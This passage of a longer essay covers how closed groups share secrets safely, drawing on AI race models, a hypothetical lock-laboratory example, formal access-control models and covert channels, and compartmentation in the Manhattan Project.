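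*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between *n* teams developing a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

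If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, all of them choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting an equally safe rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It loses *ε*/*n*, the added risk of a disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when

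$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead *Δ* over the runner-up, and equals *Δ*/*e* up to the same maximum.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

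| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest. A team that does not know whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell whether cutting corners would help, so it has less reason to cut them. Which of the other two cases is safer depends on the level of enmity and how much skill matters. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak, which becomes rare as *μ* grows. When capabilities are public, the leader becomes reckless whenever the runner-up is close, which is more common. But where enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private, as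 in the fourth row. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information in that situation and to keep it private when skill matters more or enmity is higher.

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption for a race between two states. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, state 1 wins with probability

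$$P_1 = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* is a parameter called decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning when *m* = 1 and an 88% chance when *m* = 10. A very large *m* gives the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information leads states to compete less when they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners when they learn they are close. The second effect dominates only in highly decisive races. In their main plotted example, with an enmity of 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, public information is riskier than private when *m* is above about 6 and safer below that. Even then, the difference may not be large. For the same values, the earlier model's formulas give a risk of about 49% in both cases. It is still at least as safe for a project not to know its own capability, but it can hardly avoid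 knowing about its own work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles without proving its claims, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its own stock. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented the race. In the space race, by contrast, the Americans learned from the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 that they were behind but close, and they hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. A few chosen cases cannot test the model, and the missile race fits it imperfectly. In the model, states know the range of capabilities their rivals might have, but the American estimate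 was badly wrong.

On this account, sharing information about progress is most useful early in a field's development, when nobody knows which approach will work and a small lead is worth little. It becomes more dangerous near the end, when both sides can see what remains to be done. However, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to agree on a slower pace. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Two states could hardly agree on this without some idea of which was behind.

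Neither race model lets teams ask each other questions. Teams start with whatever information they have, and they can't spy on a rival or choose to tell it anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this limitation to future work. In practice, a laboratory that asks about another's progress reveals that it is in the race too. A rival that had thought it was alone might then cancel its winter tests, even if it never answered.

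## Designing limited and temporary links between closed groups

The lock laboratory could bring in its engineer for two months with free access to the building, or for one afternoon in a locked room with a single drawing, and collect the engineer's notes at the door. Both arrangements are links, but the laboratory would reveal far more in the first.

### The settings of a link

Whoever sets up a link can choose seven things about it, more or less independently.

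| Setting | What it limits | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Which side learns from the messages | The sender may learn that somebody wants to receive |
| Capacity | How much can pass | A short secret fits through a narrow link |
| Content allowed | Which subjects people may discuss | Readers can draw inferences from permitted subjects |
| Persons | How many people could leak or become targets | Those people may repeat what they hear |
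| Duration | How long new facts can keep passing | People remember the old ones |
| Record kept | How long a breach can go unnoticed | A thief can steal the record |
| Who can close it | How long a harmful link can stay open | A sudden closure shows that something has happened |

It is easy to misjudge which way information flows across a link. When the designers ask the makers about cold weather, they get an answer, but their question also gives the makers information. A link is one-way only if the receiving side never has to ask, for example because the makers send the same monthly bulletin to everybody.

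A link between closed groups can be slow and narrow by accident, without anyone having chosen those limits to protect a particular secret. The Joint Security Commission reviewed American secrecy rules after the Cold War. Its chapter *Classification Management* describes an officer in the Gulf War who received too little intelligence in a form he could use. He regularly flew two captains to American bases in Europe, where they got more intelligence released from its compartments and brought back as much paper as they could carry.

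A limit on content works best if the list of forbidden facts is short. One general told the commission that protecting everything in a compartment was like using a hundred players to guard every blade of grass on a baseball field, when four could protect home plate. The laboratory mainly needs to avoid revealing the lock model, the weak part and the way to exploit it together.

Closing a link should be easier than opening one. If both sides had to agree before it closed, a side that was getting more than it gave could keep it open. The laboratory and the makers could agree that either may close the link alone, but that both must agree to reopen it.

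### Links that depend on one person

The simplest design is a single liaison. Each group briefs the same person on its problem and lists what that person may not repeat. The liaison visits one group, writes down whatever might help the other, has somebody in the first group check the note, and then delivers it. The same process works in the other direction. Having seen both problems, the liaison may notice that the designers' tight pin and the makers' thick grease are related, which neither group would have known to ask about. But the liaison also knows both halves of the secret, so a spy has to approach only one person to get them.

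A filter person passes on less, because they read everything on both sides but send out only instructions, without sources. Suppose the filter reads the laboratory's drawing and the makers' test logs, and finds that the thicker pin jams unless it is made from another alloy. The filter tells the designers only to change the alloy. The designers learn nothing about the logs, but they also can't check the instruction, and if the filter has misread the logs, nobody else can notice the mistake.

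The Joint Security Commission proposed a small body along these lines for the American armed forces. It would have had full access to every compartmented programme, to help programme managers tell military commanders about weapons and techniques the commanders might use. The commission wanted it to strike a balance between managers who seemed reluctant to share anything and commands that seemed to spread information too widely. But such a body would hold more secrets than any single programme, so a traitor inside it could do more damage.

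Written questions through an intermediary are slower, but they give people time to think about each sentence:

1. The designers write a question and tell the intermediary why they need the answer.
2. The intermediary removes whatever the engineer can do without, including the designers' names, and sends the rest on a fixed day.
3. The engineer writes an answer and returns it to the intermediary.
4. The intermediary removes anything the designers don't need, passes on the remainder and files both versions.

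The engineer cannot ask the designers in person what their question is for. If the groups exchange mail once a week and a vague question needs two clarifications, the designers wait three weeks for an answer that would have taken five minutes in conversation.

### Links made by editing

A group can also share its results without its methods. According to the CIA critique of 1977, the National Security Agency sometimes gave CIA analysts summaries of intercepted messages instead of full texts, and withheld technical data about how it had obtained them. Some analysts thought they needed more of the texts and technical data to make full use of the intercepts. The CIA's researchers found it almost impossible to say who was right except case by case.

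Their discussion of satellite photographs suggests what to share and what to withhold. A photograph may be inconclusive because of the sun's angle. The analyst who receives it needs to know that the satellite can take another at a different time of day, but not how its operators arrange this. A useful set of results therefore includes what further results the group sharing them could produce. If the makers report that a pin slides at −20 °C, they could add that they can test at −40 °C.

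Removing the methods usually removes some of the substance too. The CIA critique cites an estimate that editing a report for wider release may cut a quarter to a third of it. Two experienced analysts admitted that, with deadlines close and little guidance, they quickly cut everything that looked sensitive to be safe. Editing also works only if the information could plausibly have come from a less sensitive source. Deleting a person's name from the report doesn't protect them if they were the only one in the room.

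A tear line lets one document serve two sets of readers. The part above the line shows where the information came from, and the part below gives the substance in a form suitable for wider release. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, set out the procedure in a 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. The lower part must be consistent with the full report. If a report lacks a suitable tear line, another agency can request one through a named contact, stating who will read it and what they will use it for. The requesting agency may propose wording, which the originating agency must approve. Routine requests should get a response within seven days and urgent ones within 24 hours. A refusal must include reasons, and the requester can appeal.

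Stating the intended use helps the editor keep what the reader needs, but between rival groups it would also reveal the reader's plans. A reader who doesn't know the source can't judge how far to trust the report, so the directive sensibly requires tear lines about unevaluated domestic threats to indicate how credible the source is. Agencies must also tell recipients if that assessment changes.

The laboratory could put the drawing in the upper part and use the lower part to advise owners of one model to fit a second lock. A thief who read the lower part would still learn which model to study, so the laboratory would have to restrict both parts and allow more people to read the lower one.

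### Links for a single occasion

A supervised visit lets an outsider see a project's work once. The visitor sends questions beforehand, and the hosts choose a route and put away unrelated work. An escort stays within earshot throughout, and somebody reads the visitor's notes before the visitor leaves. A visitor may spot things that nobody would think to write down, such as a designer filing a pin to make it fit. This also means the hosts can't be sure what an expert visitor has noticed, and they can't edit what the visitor remembers. The hosts may also learn something from where the visitor stops to look.

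Two groups may need a link only if a particular event occurs. They can agree in advance on the event, the people involved, the facts to share and a closing date, and leave the facts in a sealed envelope with someone they both trust. The laboratory might choose as the trigger the first confirmed burglary that uses its method. A named person at the makers would then receive the warning and could question the designers for 30 days, after which the link would close unless both sides signed an extension.

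Opening such a link itself reveals information. Anyone who knows about the agreement and sees the envelope leave can infer that thieves have found the method. The groups could hide this by holding a short call every month, whether or not they had anything to report, but the link would then be permanent.

### Formal rules for reading and writing

When people with different clearances began to share one computer, computer scientists had to state rules of this kind exactly. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) defines a compromise as access to information without the right clearance or need to know. Its model was meant to establish security with certainty, not just make a leak unlikely, and it covers only what happens inside the computer.

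The policy known as Bell–LaPadula has two rules. Nobody may read information above their own level, and nobody may write information to a lower level. Anderson, Stajano and Lee, in *Security Policies*, express both rules with labels. Every user and every file has a label consisting of a level, such as Secret, and a set of compartments. Label *a* dominates label *b* if

$$\text{level}(a) \ge \text{level}(b) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{compartments}(a) \supseteq \text{compartments}(b)$$

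The symbol ⊇ means that *a* includes every compartment in *b*. Users may read a file only if their label dominates the file's label, and may write to it only if the file's label dominates theirs. An official with Top Secret clearance therefore can't read a Secret file in the Crypto compartment unless they belong to that compartment.

The ban on writing down applies even to people who have passed a background check. Its original purpose was to stop malicious programs, because a cleared user might unknowingly run one that copied secrets into files an attacker could read. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* gives a reason that applies to the users themselves. People's minds hold a mix of more and less secret knowledge, and they can't sort it neatly when they write a less secret document.

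Under these strict rules, a liaison can read both groups' files but can't write anything that either group can read. Suppose the designers' files have the label (Secret, {Method}) and the makers' files have the label (Secret, {Tests}). Neither label dominates the other, so neither group can read the other's files. A liaison with the label (Secret, {Method, Tests}) can read both. But any file the liaison writes must have a label that dominates the liaison's own, so neither group can read it.

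In practice, an authorised person, called a trusted subject, may release information downwards. A liaison, a filter person and the writer of a tear line all need this exemption to be useful. The model therefore shows where a link depends on somebody's judgement, but doesn't help that person decide what to release.

The rules allow a one-way link upwards. If the makers' bulletin is unclassified, the laboratory can read all of it without the makers knowing which pages interested the designers. But the laboratory can't ask for a new copy of a smudged page, because the makers would then know that somebody wanted that page.

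In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash modelled financial firms whose analysts advise competing companies. What an analyst may read depends on what they have already read. The firm keeps a set of files on each company and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A new analyst may open any company's files. After opening one oil company's files, the analyst may still read a bank's files, but not another oil company's.

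The firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class of competitors, and it may need more if analysts choose freely which companies to work on. If five analysts each take a different car manufacturer but all choose the same oil company, none of them can read the files of its competitor.

Brewer and Nash also had to restrict writing. Suppose one analyst has read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, while another has read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, the second can read them there. Analysts may therefore write to a company's files only if they can't read another company's information in its original form. Under this rule, a liaison who had read both sides' original files could write to neither, much as under Bell–LaPadula. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) points out how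 restrictive the rule is and proposes adding walls as information moves instead.

Information may pass freely between groups once it no longer identifies the company it came from. This works only if there are enough companies that readers can't guess which one it was. If a market has only two oil companies, an analyst who has read one company's files will know at once which company any anonymous figures came from.

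The model also shows why a link needs a record. Brewer and Nash describe managers who want one analyst to take over from a sick colleague. The managers first have to know what the replacement has already read, which Bell–LaPadula's labels don't record. The laboratory would need the same kind of history before it changed its liaison. But a computer can record only which files people open. If two analysts discuss the oil companies over lunch, the system will still apply its rules as if neither had learned about the other's clients.

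### Channels that nobody intended

A link can carry information in ways its designers never intended. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from sending the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks every message, the program can encode data in its bill, which the owner has to see. It can also open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects, or alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use so that the owner sees the machine speed up and slow down.

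Lampson uses the term "covert channel" for a path that nobody intended for communication, such as the machine's speed. With suitable coding, a program can send data reliably through such a channel however small its effect on the machine, although it may take a long time. The customer may never find out, because a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike bad work, which shows up as wrong answers.

People who link two groups can also leak information through how long they take to answer. An engineer who answers dull questions within an hour but puzzles over the important one for a day reveals which is important. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, calls this a timing channel, because the information lies in when something happens.

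Lampson's main remedy is to let the customer determine in advance everything the owner will see. The customer could set the bill from published prices, as companies do with purchase orders. The laboratory could similarly send every reply on a Friday, on a one-page form, though an answer that is ready on Monday would then have to wait. Lampson adds that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. A liaison's secretary and translator would likewise need the same limits as the liaison.

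If complete confinement is too expensive, the customer can accept a small leak and limit its size. Lampson thinks a restricted form of bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

### How much twenty answers can carry

A bit is the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. Quantitative information flow is the study of how far a leak reduces an observer's uncertainty, usually measured in bits. Tens of bits may sound negligible, but each well-chosen question can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 answers can distinguish

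$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

possibilities. To see how, number them from 0 to 1,048,575 and write each number in binary, with 20 digits. The asker asks whether the first digit is a 1, then the second, and so on. Each answer leaves half of the remaining possibilities, and the twentieth leaves one. The asker can even write all 20 questions in advance.

Badly chosen questions reveal much less. An asker who tries the possibilities one at a time has only about a 1 in 52,000 chance of finding the right one with 20 answers. A limit on capacity guards against the worst case, because *k* yes-or-no answers can multiply an observer's chance of naming the secret in one guess by at most 2*ᵏ*, whatever the questions. Ten answers can raise a chance of 1 in 1,048,576 to at most 1 in 1,024.

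The laboratory could use this to set a limit on the number of answers. With 1,000 models of lock and 64 parts in each, there are 64,000 combinations of model and part, and 16 answers can single one out. If a thief starts with no idea which combination is the weak one, nine answers keep the chance of a correct guess below 1%, because 512/64,000 is 0.8%. But if the thief already knows the model, the chance is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, before any questions are answered, so no limit can keep it below 1%.

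The budget has to include everything the observer can see. If an engineer may answer yes, answer no or refuse to answer, each question has three possible responses, and 13 responses can distinguish more than 1.5 million possibilities. If a yes or no can arrive on any of eight days, and the engineer controls the day, each reply can carry four bits, so five replies can carry as much information as 20 yes-or-no replies that always arrive on a fixed day.

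The number of bits a link carries doesn't measure the harm they can do. Twenty yes-or-no answers can't convey a detailed blueprint, but they can tell a reader which of a million published documents to look up. Even a single answer confirming that there is a cheap way to defeat the lock is an idea hazard. Narrow links therefore protect long secrets, such as blueprints, much better than short ones, such as a name or a date.

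### What closing a link can do

Lampson requires a confined program to be memoryless, which means that it keeps nothing from one use to the next. Programmers can meet this condition, but engineers still remember what they learned through a link after it closes. Closing the link only stops new facts from passing and new people from learning the old ones.

An engineer who learns a fact at month *a* adds *T* − *a* person-months of exposure if the fact stays dangerous until month *T*, regardless of when the link closes. The earlier figure of two person-months, for an engineer who joined for the last two months of the repair, covered exposure only until the repair was finished. If fitting the new part to people's doors takes another year, that engineer adds 14 person-months. An engineer who saw the drawing for one week at the very start and then went home would add 18. For a single fact, opening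 the link late is therefore more useful than closing it early.

Short periods of access can increase the number of people who see the material. The CIA critique describes two Navy compartments that gave the agency too few places for the analysts who needed them. Managers rotated people through these places by briefing and then debriefing them, which the critique calls "compartmentation defeating its own purposes". If ten places went to ten new people each month, 120 people would have read the material within a year, though no more than ten would have had access at once.

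Time limits work well for perishable information. The Joint Security Commission notes that an invasion date may need protection for days, while the identity of a confidential source may need it for decades. An officer who learns the date two days before the landing adds two person-days of exposure and can do little harm with it afterwards, but one who learns a source's name remains a risk for as long as the source could come to harm, even if the officer's access lasts only two days. ODNI applies this idea to tear lines for public terrorism alerts, which must state how long the content applies, if known.

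Temporary links also help in short projects whose work changes quickly. An engineer who leaves after the first month knows a design for repairing the lock that the laboratory may have abandoned by the third. Their knowledge of how to exploit the lock's weakness stays current longer, because the weakness itself hasn't changed.

The laboratory can instead employ the engineer until the secret expires, which here means all 14 months until most doors have the new part. This makes the engineer less likely to let something slip to old colleagues, but the laboratory has to pay the engineer for a year when it may have little work for them, and the makers lose their expert.

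A known closing date also creates an unveiling hazard if the two sides stay honest only because they hope for further exchanges. They can reduce the temptation to cheat by exchanging the most valuable items early and simultaneously, or by having a third party hold those items until both sides have delivered.

### A link for the lock laboratory

The laboratory needs facts about many locks and criticism of one repair. A single link for both would have to carry as much information as the criticism requires and stay open as long as it takes to collect the facts, so the laboratory would do better with two separate links.

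The laboratory can get the facts by taking every maker's service bulletins for all models from the first day. One clerk receives the bulletins, and the designers read them without replying. The designers may learn that a maker has changed an alloy, that another model uses the same pin, or that owners have reported unexplained burglaries. If the makers don't normally send bulletins to outsiders, the laboratory has to ask for them, and it should ask for all of them.

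For the criticism, the laboratory can bring in one engineer on these terms:

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Direction | Both ways inside the laboratory, with no messages to the makers |
| Capacity | One drawing and one set of test results, which the engineer reads in one room and cannot copy |
| Content allowed | The weak pin and the repair, but not how the laboratory searches for weaknesses |
| Persons | One named engineer and two designers |
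| Duration | Opens once the repair has passed the laboratory's own tests, not before the fifth month, and closes after two months |
| Record kept | A log, locked in the laboratory, of what the engineer has read |
| Who can close it | Either side alone, with both needed to reopen it |

The ban on messages to the makers follows from the budget for answers. The engineer's colleagues know which model the engineer specialises in, so they would start with a 1 in 64 chance of guessing the part, and they might identify it from one question about pins in cold weather. The laboratory should buy a freezer and let the engineer test the thicker pin in it. The engineer would then have to work without the makers' years of test records, and a few weeks in a freezer may not reproduce what several winters do to grease.

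The opening condition keeps the engineer from learning about the weakness months before there is a repair to criticise. But the condition might never be met, because the designers could be stuck on a problem that the engineer could solve. If the repair hasn't passed its tests by the end of the fifth month, the designers should decide again whether to open the link instead of waiting indefinitely.

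The engineer adds 14 person-months, including the year of fitting, compared with 180 if the laboratory had told ten of the makers' engineers on the first day. These figures leave out what happens once the repair is ready, when the makers' factories will need a drawing of the new pin and anyone who compares it with the old one can see which part was weak.

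## What the wartime atomic projects show

The scientists and officers who built the first atomic bombs shared information and materials between closed groups in several ways. They passed papers around a restricted list, sent single visitors between sealed sites, and gave a partner laboratory a material without the method for processing it. Letters and official reports record some of these cases, but the most vivid ones come from memoirs. The historian Wellerstein warns in *The Smyth Report* (2017) that memoirs of the bomb are unreliable because people thought about it so differently before and after Hiroshima. General Groves, by contrast, complained that historians rely too much on documents and ignore the characters of the people involved.

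### Breit's committee

The first attempt to keep fission research out of the journals failed. In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, and a few friends proposed a pact between laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately.

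In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters and interviews to work out why Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact. They doubted that everyone would keep to it, and they might have lost funding if others published first. They had also read a news release that wrongly credited an American group with their latest discovery. Their refusal was enough to end the scheme. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

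A year later Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a scheme that worked. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, when the editors of American journals were unsure whether to print a paper on fission, they sent it to Breit. He usually circulated it to a small subcommittee and told the editors its decision. According to Weart, a limited number of researchers could read the sensitive papers, and Breit told editors that he expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit.

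Breit later told Weart (*Gregory Breit*, 1975) that he had named the subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He trusted the physicists he wrote to, though nobody had officially cleared them. He left out Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy longer than anyone, because some people were prejudiced against him.

The accounts differ on some points. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart's article puts it around the beginning of June. Smyth names Luther Eisenhart as chairman of the parent committee, but Breit remembered Frank Jewett in that role. Weart also writes that physicists ran the scheme without any government participation. But Smyth's list of subcommittee members includes Lyman Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards and chaired the president's committee on uranium.

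Some physicists had already begun to withhold results. At Columbia University, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the figure secret, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him not to publish it. Later in 1940, German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. For that to happen, the Germans would have had to trust the figure over their own measurements and then build a reactor in time for it to matter.

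The scheme also came too late for one important paper. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper that described a route from uranium to the element later called plutonium. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had carried out the first step of that route. They had not realized that their result was relevant to fission. Turner's paper would have shown them the connection, so withholding it made it harder for them to recognize that their result was sensitive. The protests that followed helped Breit win support. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that when another Berkeley group discovered plutonium that December, its members sent two letters to the same journal, but the details were not published until after the war.

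Breit had an easier task than Szilard. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, so he needed only American editors to agree. Nearly all important physics papers in the country went through one journal's office. The German advance into France had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

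Smyth praises the scientists' complete cooperation, but adds that the committee soon received almost no papers because most physicists had joined the war effort. The committee could not hide the resulting gap in the journals, which Flyorov noticed in 1942.

### Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's colloquium

Breit went on to supervise early work on the bomb but resigned the next year, frustrated by slow progress and security breaches, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. His job eventually went to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who wanted his scientists to be able to discuss the whole problem with each other.

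Groves took charge of the project in 1942 and ran it in compartments. According to *The Work On The Atomic Bomb*, a chapter of the Smyth Report, secrecy and safety were the main reasons for isolating the design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and cutting its unnecessary connections with the outside world. But within the laboratory, Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium where scientists from different divisions heard about each other's work. Groves disliked it but let it continue. The two policies could coexist because Los Alamos was one large compartment, where scientists could talk fairly openly with each other but not with outsiders. The drawback was that anyone inside could learn far more than their own task required.

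Richard Feynman worked under both policies as a young physicist and described them some thirty years later in a talk, *Los Alamos From Below*. He said his superior at Princeton sent him to Chicago before Los Alamos was ready. He visited each research group there and learned its problem well enough to start work on it. One group had spent three months on a problem when he suggested another approach, and they solved it in half an hour. He then carried most of the secret back to Princeton, where he told his colleagues everything he had learned, including what the bomb was going to be like.

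At Los Alamos, Feynman took over a group that used IBM business machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. The Army had chosen clever young men with engineering ability to run the machines but had not told them what the numbers meant. They had finished only three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for Feynman to tell the men what the work was for. They then began working at night without supervision and invented better methods. By Feynman's count, they finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate.

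Feynman attributes all of this to the explanation, but his account includes other possible causes. His predecessor had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone, so the group also gained a more attentive manager. The group also began running two or three problems through the machines at once. Feynman recalls a colleague saying that the group was finishing nearly two problems a month, not three. The explanation probably did help, since people who know what a number means can more easily improve the calculation, but we can't tell from this account how much.

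Feynman's stories about the mail show how a rule about permitted subjects can fail. Censors read the scientists' letters but allowed complaints about the administration. Feynman bet someone that he could reveal a hole in the laboratory's fence. He wrote a complaint about the administration that gave the hole's size and position, and the censors let it through.

### Segrè and Feynman at Oak Ridge

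The most serious harm from compartments in these accounts was one that nearly happened at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project separated the explosive isotope of uranium from the rest. Senior staff knew they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb worked. The people below them did not know what their work was for. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much of the isotope a sample contained, but the staff kept getting the measurements wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and see what they were doing. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place, but he eventually went.

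Segrè had come about the measurements, but he noticed workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said they would. The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that a far smaller amount in solution can start a reaction that kills people nearby, because the water slows neutrons down, which makes them much more effective at causing fission.

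Oppenheimer asked Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where material would accumulate, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts. Robert Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead. He found conditions even worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the stack on the other side of the wall.

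A colonel at Oak Ridge wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules reliably without understanding them. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were given the explanation. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

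The boxes behind the wall suggest that Feynman was right. A rule limiting the number of boxes in each room would have allowed a stack on each side of the wall, but someone who knew that neutrons pass through walls would have seen the danger. A longer list of rules could have covered walls too, but whoever wrote it would have had to foresee every arrangement of tanks and boxes in a plant they had barely visited.

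Feynman's lecture covered material that was elementary at Los Alamos. As far as his account shows, he explained how neutrons behave and how to keep uranium safe, but not how to design a bomb. The Oak Ridge engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant. When Feynman returned some months later to check the plans, he couldn't read the symbols on the blueprints. To find out whether one of them was a valve, he pointed at it and asked what would happen if it got stuck. It was a valve, and the engineers found a fault they had overlooked.

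Three visits by two people therefore corrected a danger that the Army's precautions had hidden. The danger was real, and nobody at Oak Ridge could have asked Los Alamos about it, because they didn't know enough to suspect it. Segrè discovered it only because he had gone to investigate something else. Feynman is the only witness to much of this, and he tells it as a comic story in which he becomes a hero by luck. His claim that the plant "would have blown up" if nobody had acted seems stronger than his own description of the danger as a deadly burst of radiation.

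### Irradiated uranium for Montreal

At the Montreal Laboratory, British and Canadian scientists worked on reactors with French colleagues who had escaped the German invasion. The Americans supplied the laboratory with uranium that had been inside a reactor and so contained a little plutonium, but they did not share their method of extracting the plutonium.

The chemists in Montreal used this uranium to develop their own method. Having the real material let them test their guesses, because they could try a solvent and see at once whether it extracted the plutonium. Withholding the method delayed the Montreal team and made two allied groups solve the same problem separately, but it did not keep the capability from Montreal. To delay the team for longer, the Americans would have had to withhold the uranium as well, and the laboratory could then have contributed much less.

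The link also leaked material, which written rules about methods could not prevent. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the laboratory, gave Soviet agents small samples of uranium.

### The Smyth Report

In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American war research, proposed a technical history of the atomic bomb project for release after the bomb's first use. Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote it, and President Truman approved its publication within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. The British agreed reluctantly.

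Wellerstein finds two motives for the Smyth Report. Bush and Conant wanted citizens to know enough to make decisions about atomic energy. Groves wanted to define what people who had worked on the project could talk about. About 500,000 of them would soon be going home, and he feared that without clear limits they would give away its secrets piece by piece. Under his rule, they could discuss anything in the report but risked prosecution under the Espionage Act for discussing anything beyond it. According to the official history quoted in OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, officials expected that releasing some information would make the rest easier to keep secret.

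Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman wrote rules for what the report could contain. Quist reproduces them as three pairs of conditions:

1. The information is important for understanding the project as a whole, or is of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists generally know it already, or could deduce or guess it from what they know and the fact that the project succeeded.
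3. It has no real bearing on making atomic bombs, or 15 competent scientists could discover it within a year.

Quist says that information had to meet at least one condition in every pair. But the rules as he quotes them join the first pair to the second with "and", and the second to the third with "or". Read literally, they required one condition from the first pair and one from either of the others. On Quist's reading, Smyth could publish only what other scientists already knew or could guess, so the test of what 15 scientists could discover would almost never have excluded anything more. On the literal reading, that test could change what qualified. The literal reading also fits Wellerstein's summary, in which information could qualify by being known, obvious or irrelevant to making bombs.

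The second pair of conditions reflects what the bombings had revealed. After Hiroshima everyone knew that an atomic bomb could work, and Quist counts the two bombings as the first two declassifications of atomic information. The second bombing showed that plutonium could be used in a weapon.

*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes letters from 1945 that show how the rules changed Smyth's chapter on Los Alamos. Smyth told Oppenheimer that he would have to remove every approach to the design of the weapon itself. Groves also wanted to cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry because ordinary scientists could not do such work without special materials. Smyth said he wasn't sure how to apply this criterion. Basic nuclear physics stayed in. Groves and Conant also asked Smyth to name more people, because Groves feared that scientists who felt overlooked might reveal secrets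 while claiming credit.

The cuts left a misleading picture. The final report has two paragraphs on the Hanford plutonium works, which used a fifth of the project's resources. For years, Smyth received angry letters from chemists and metallurgists who felt he had left them out of the history. Later histories kept the emphasis on physicists. Wellerstein thinks secrecy was only part of the reason, since physicists dominated the project's leadership and naturally thought their own contribution was the most important. In *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, von Hippel rejects the charge that the report was misinformation. Smyth did warn in his preface that secrecy had affected the details and the general emphasis, but readers who knew of the gaps would not necessarily know where they were.

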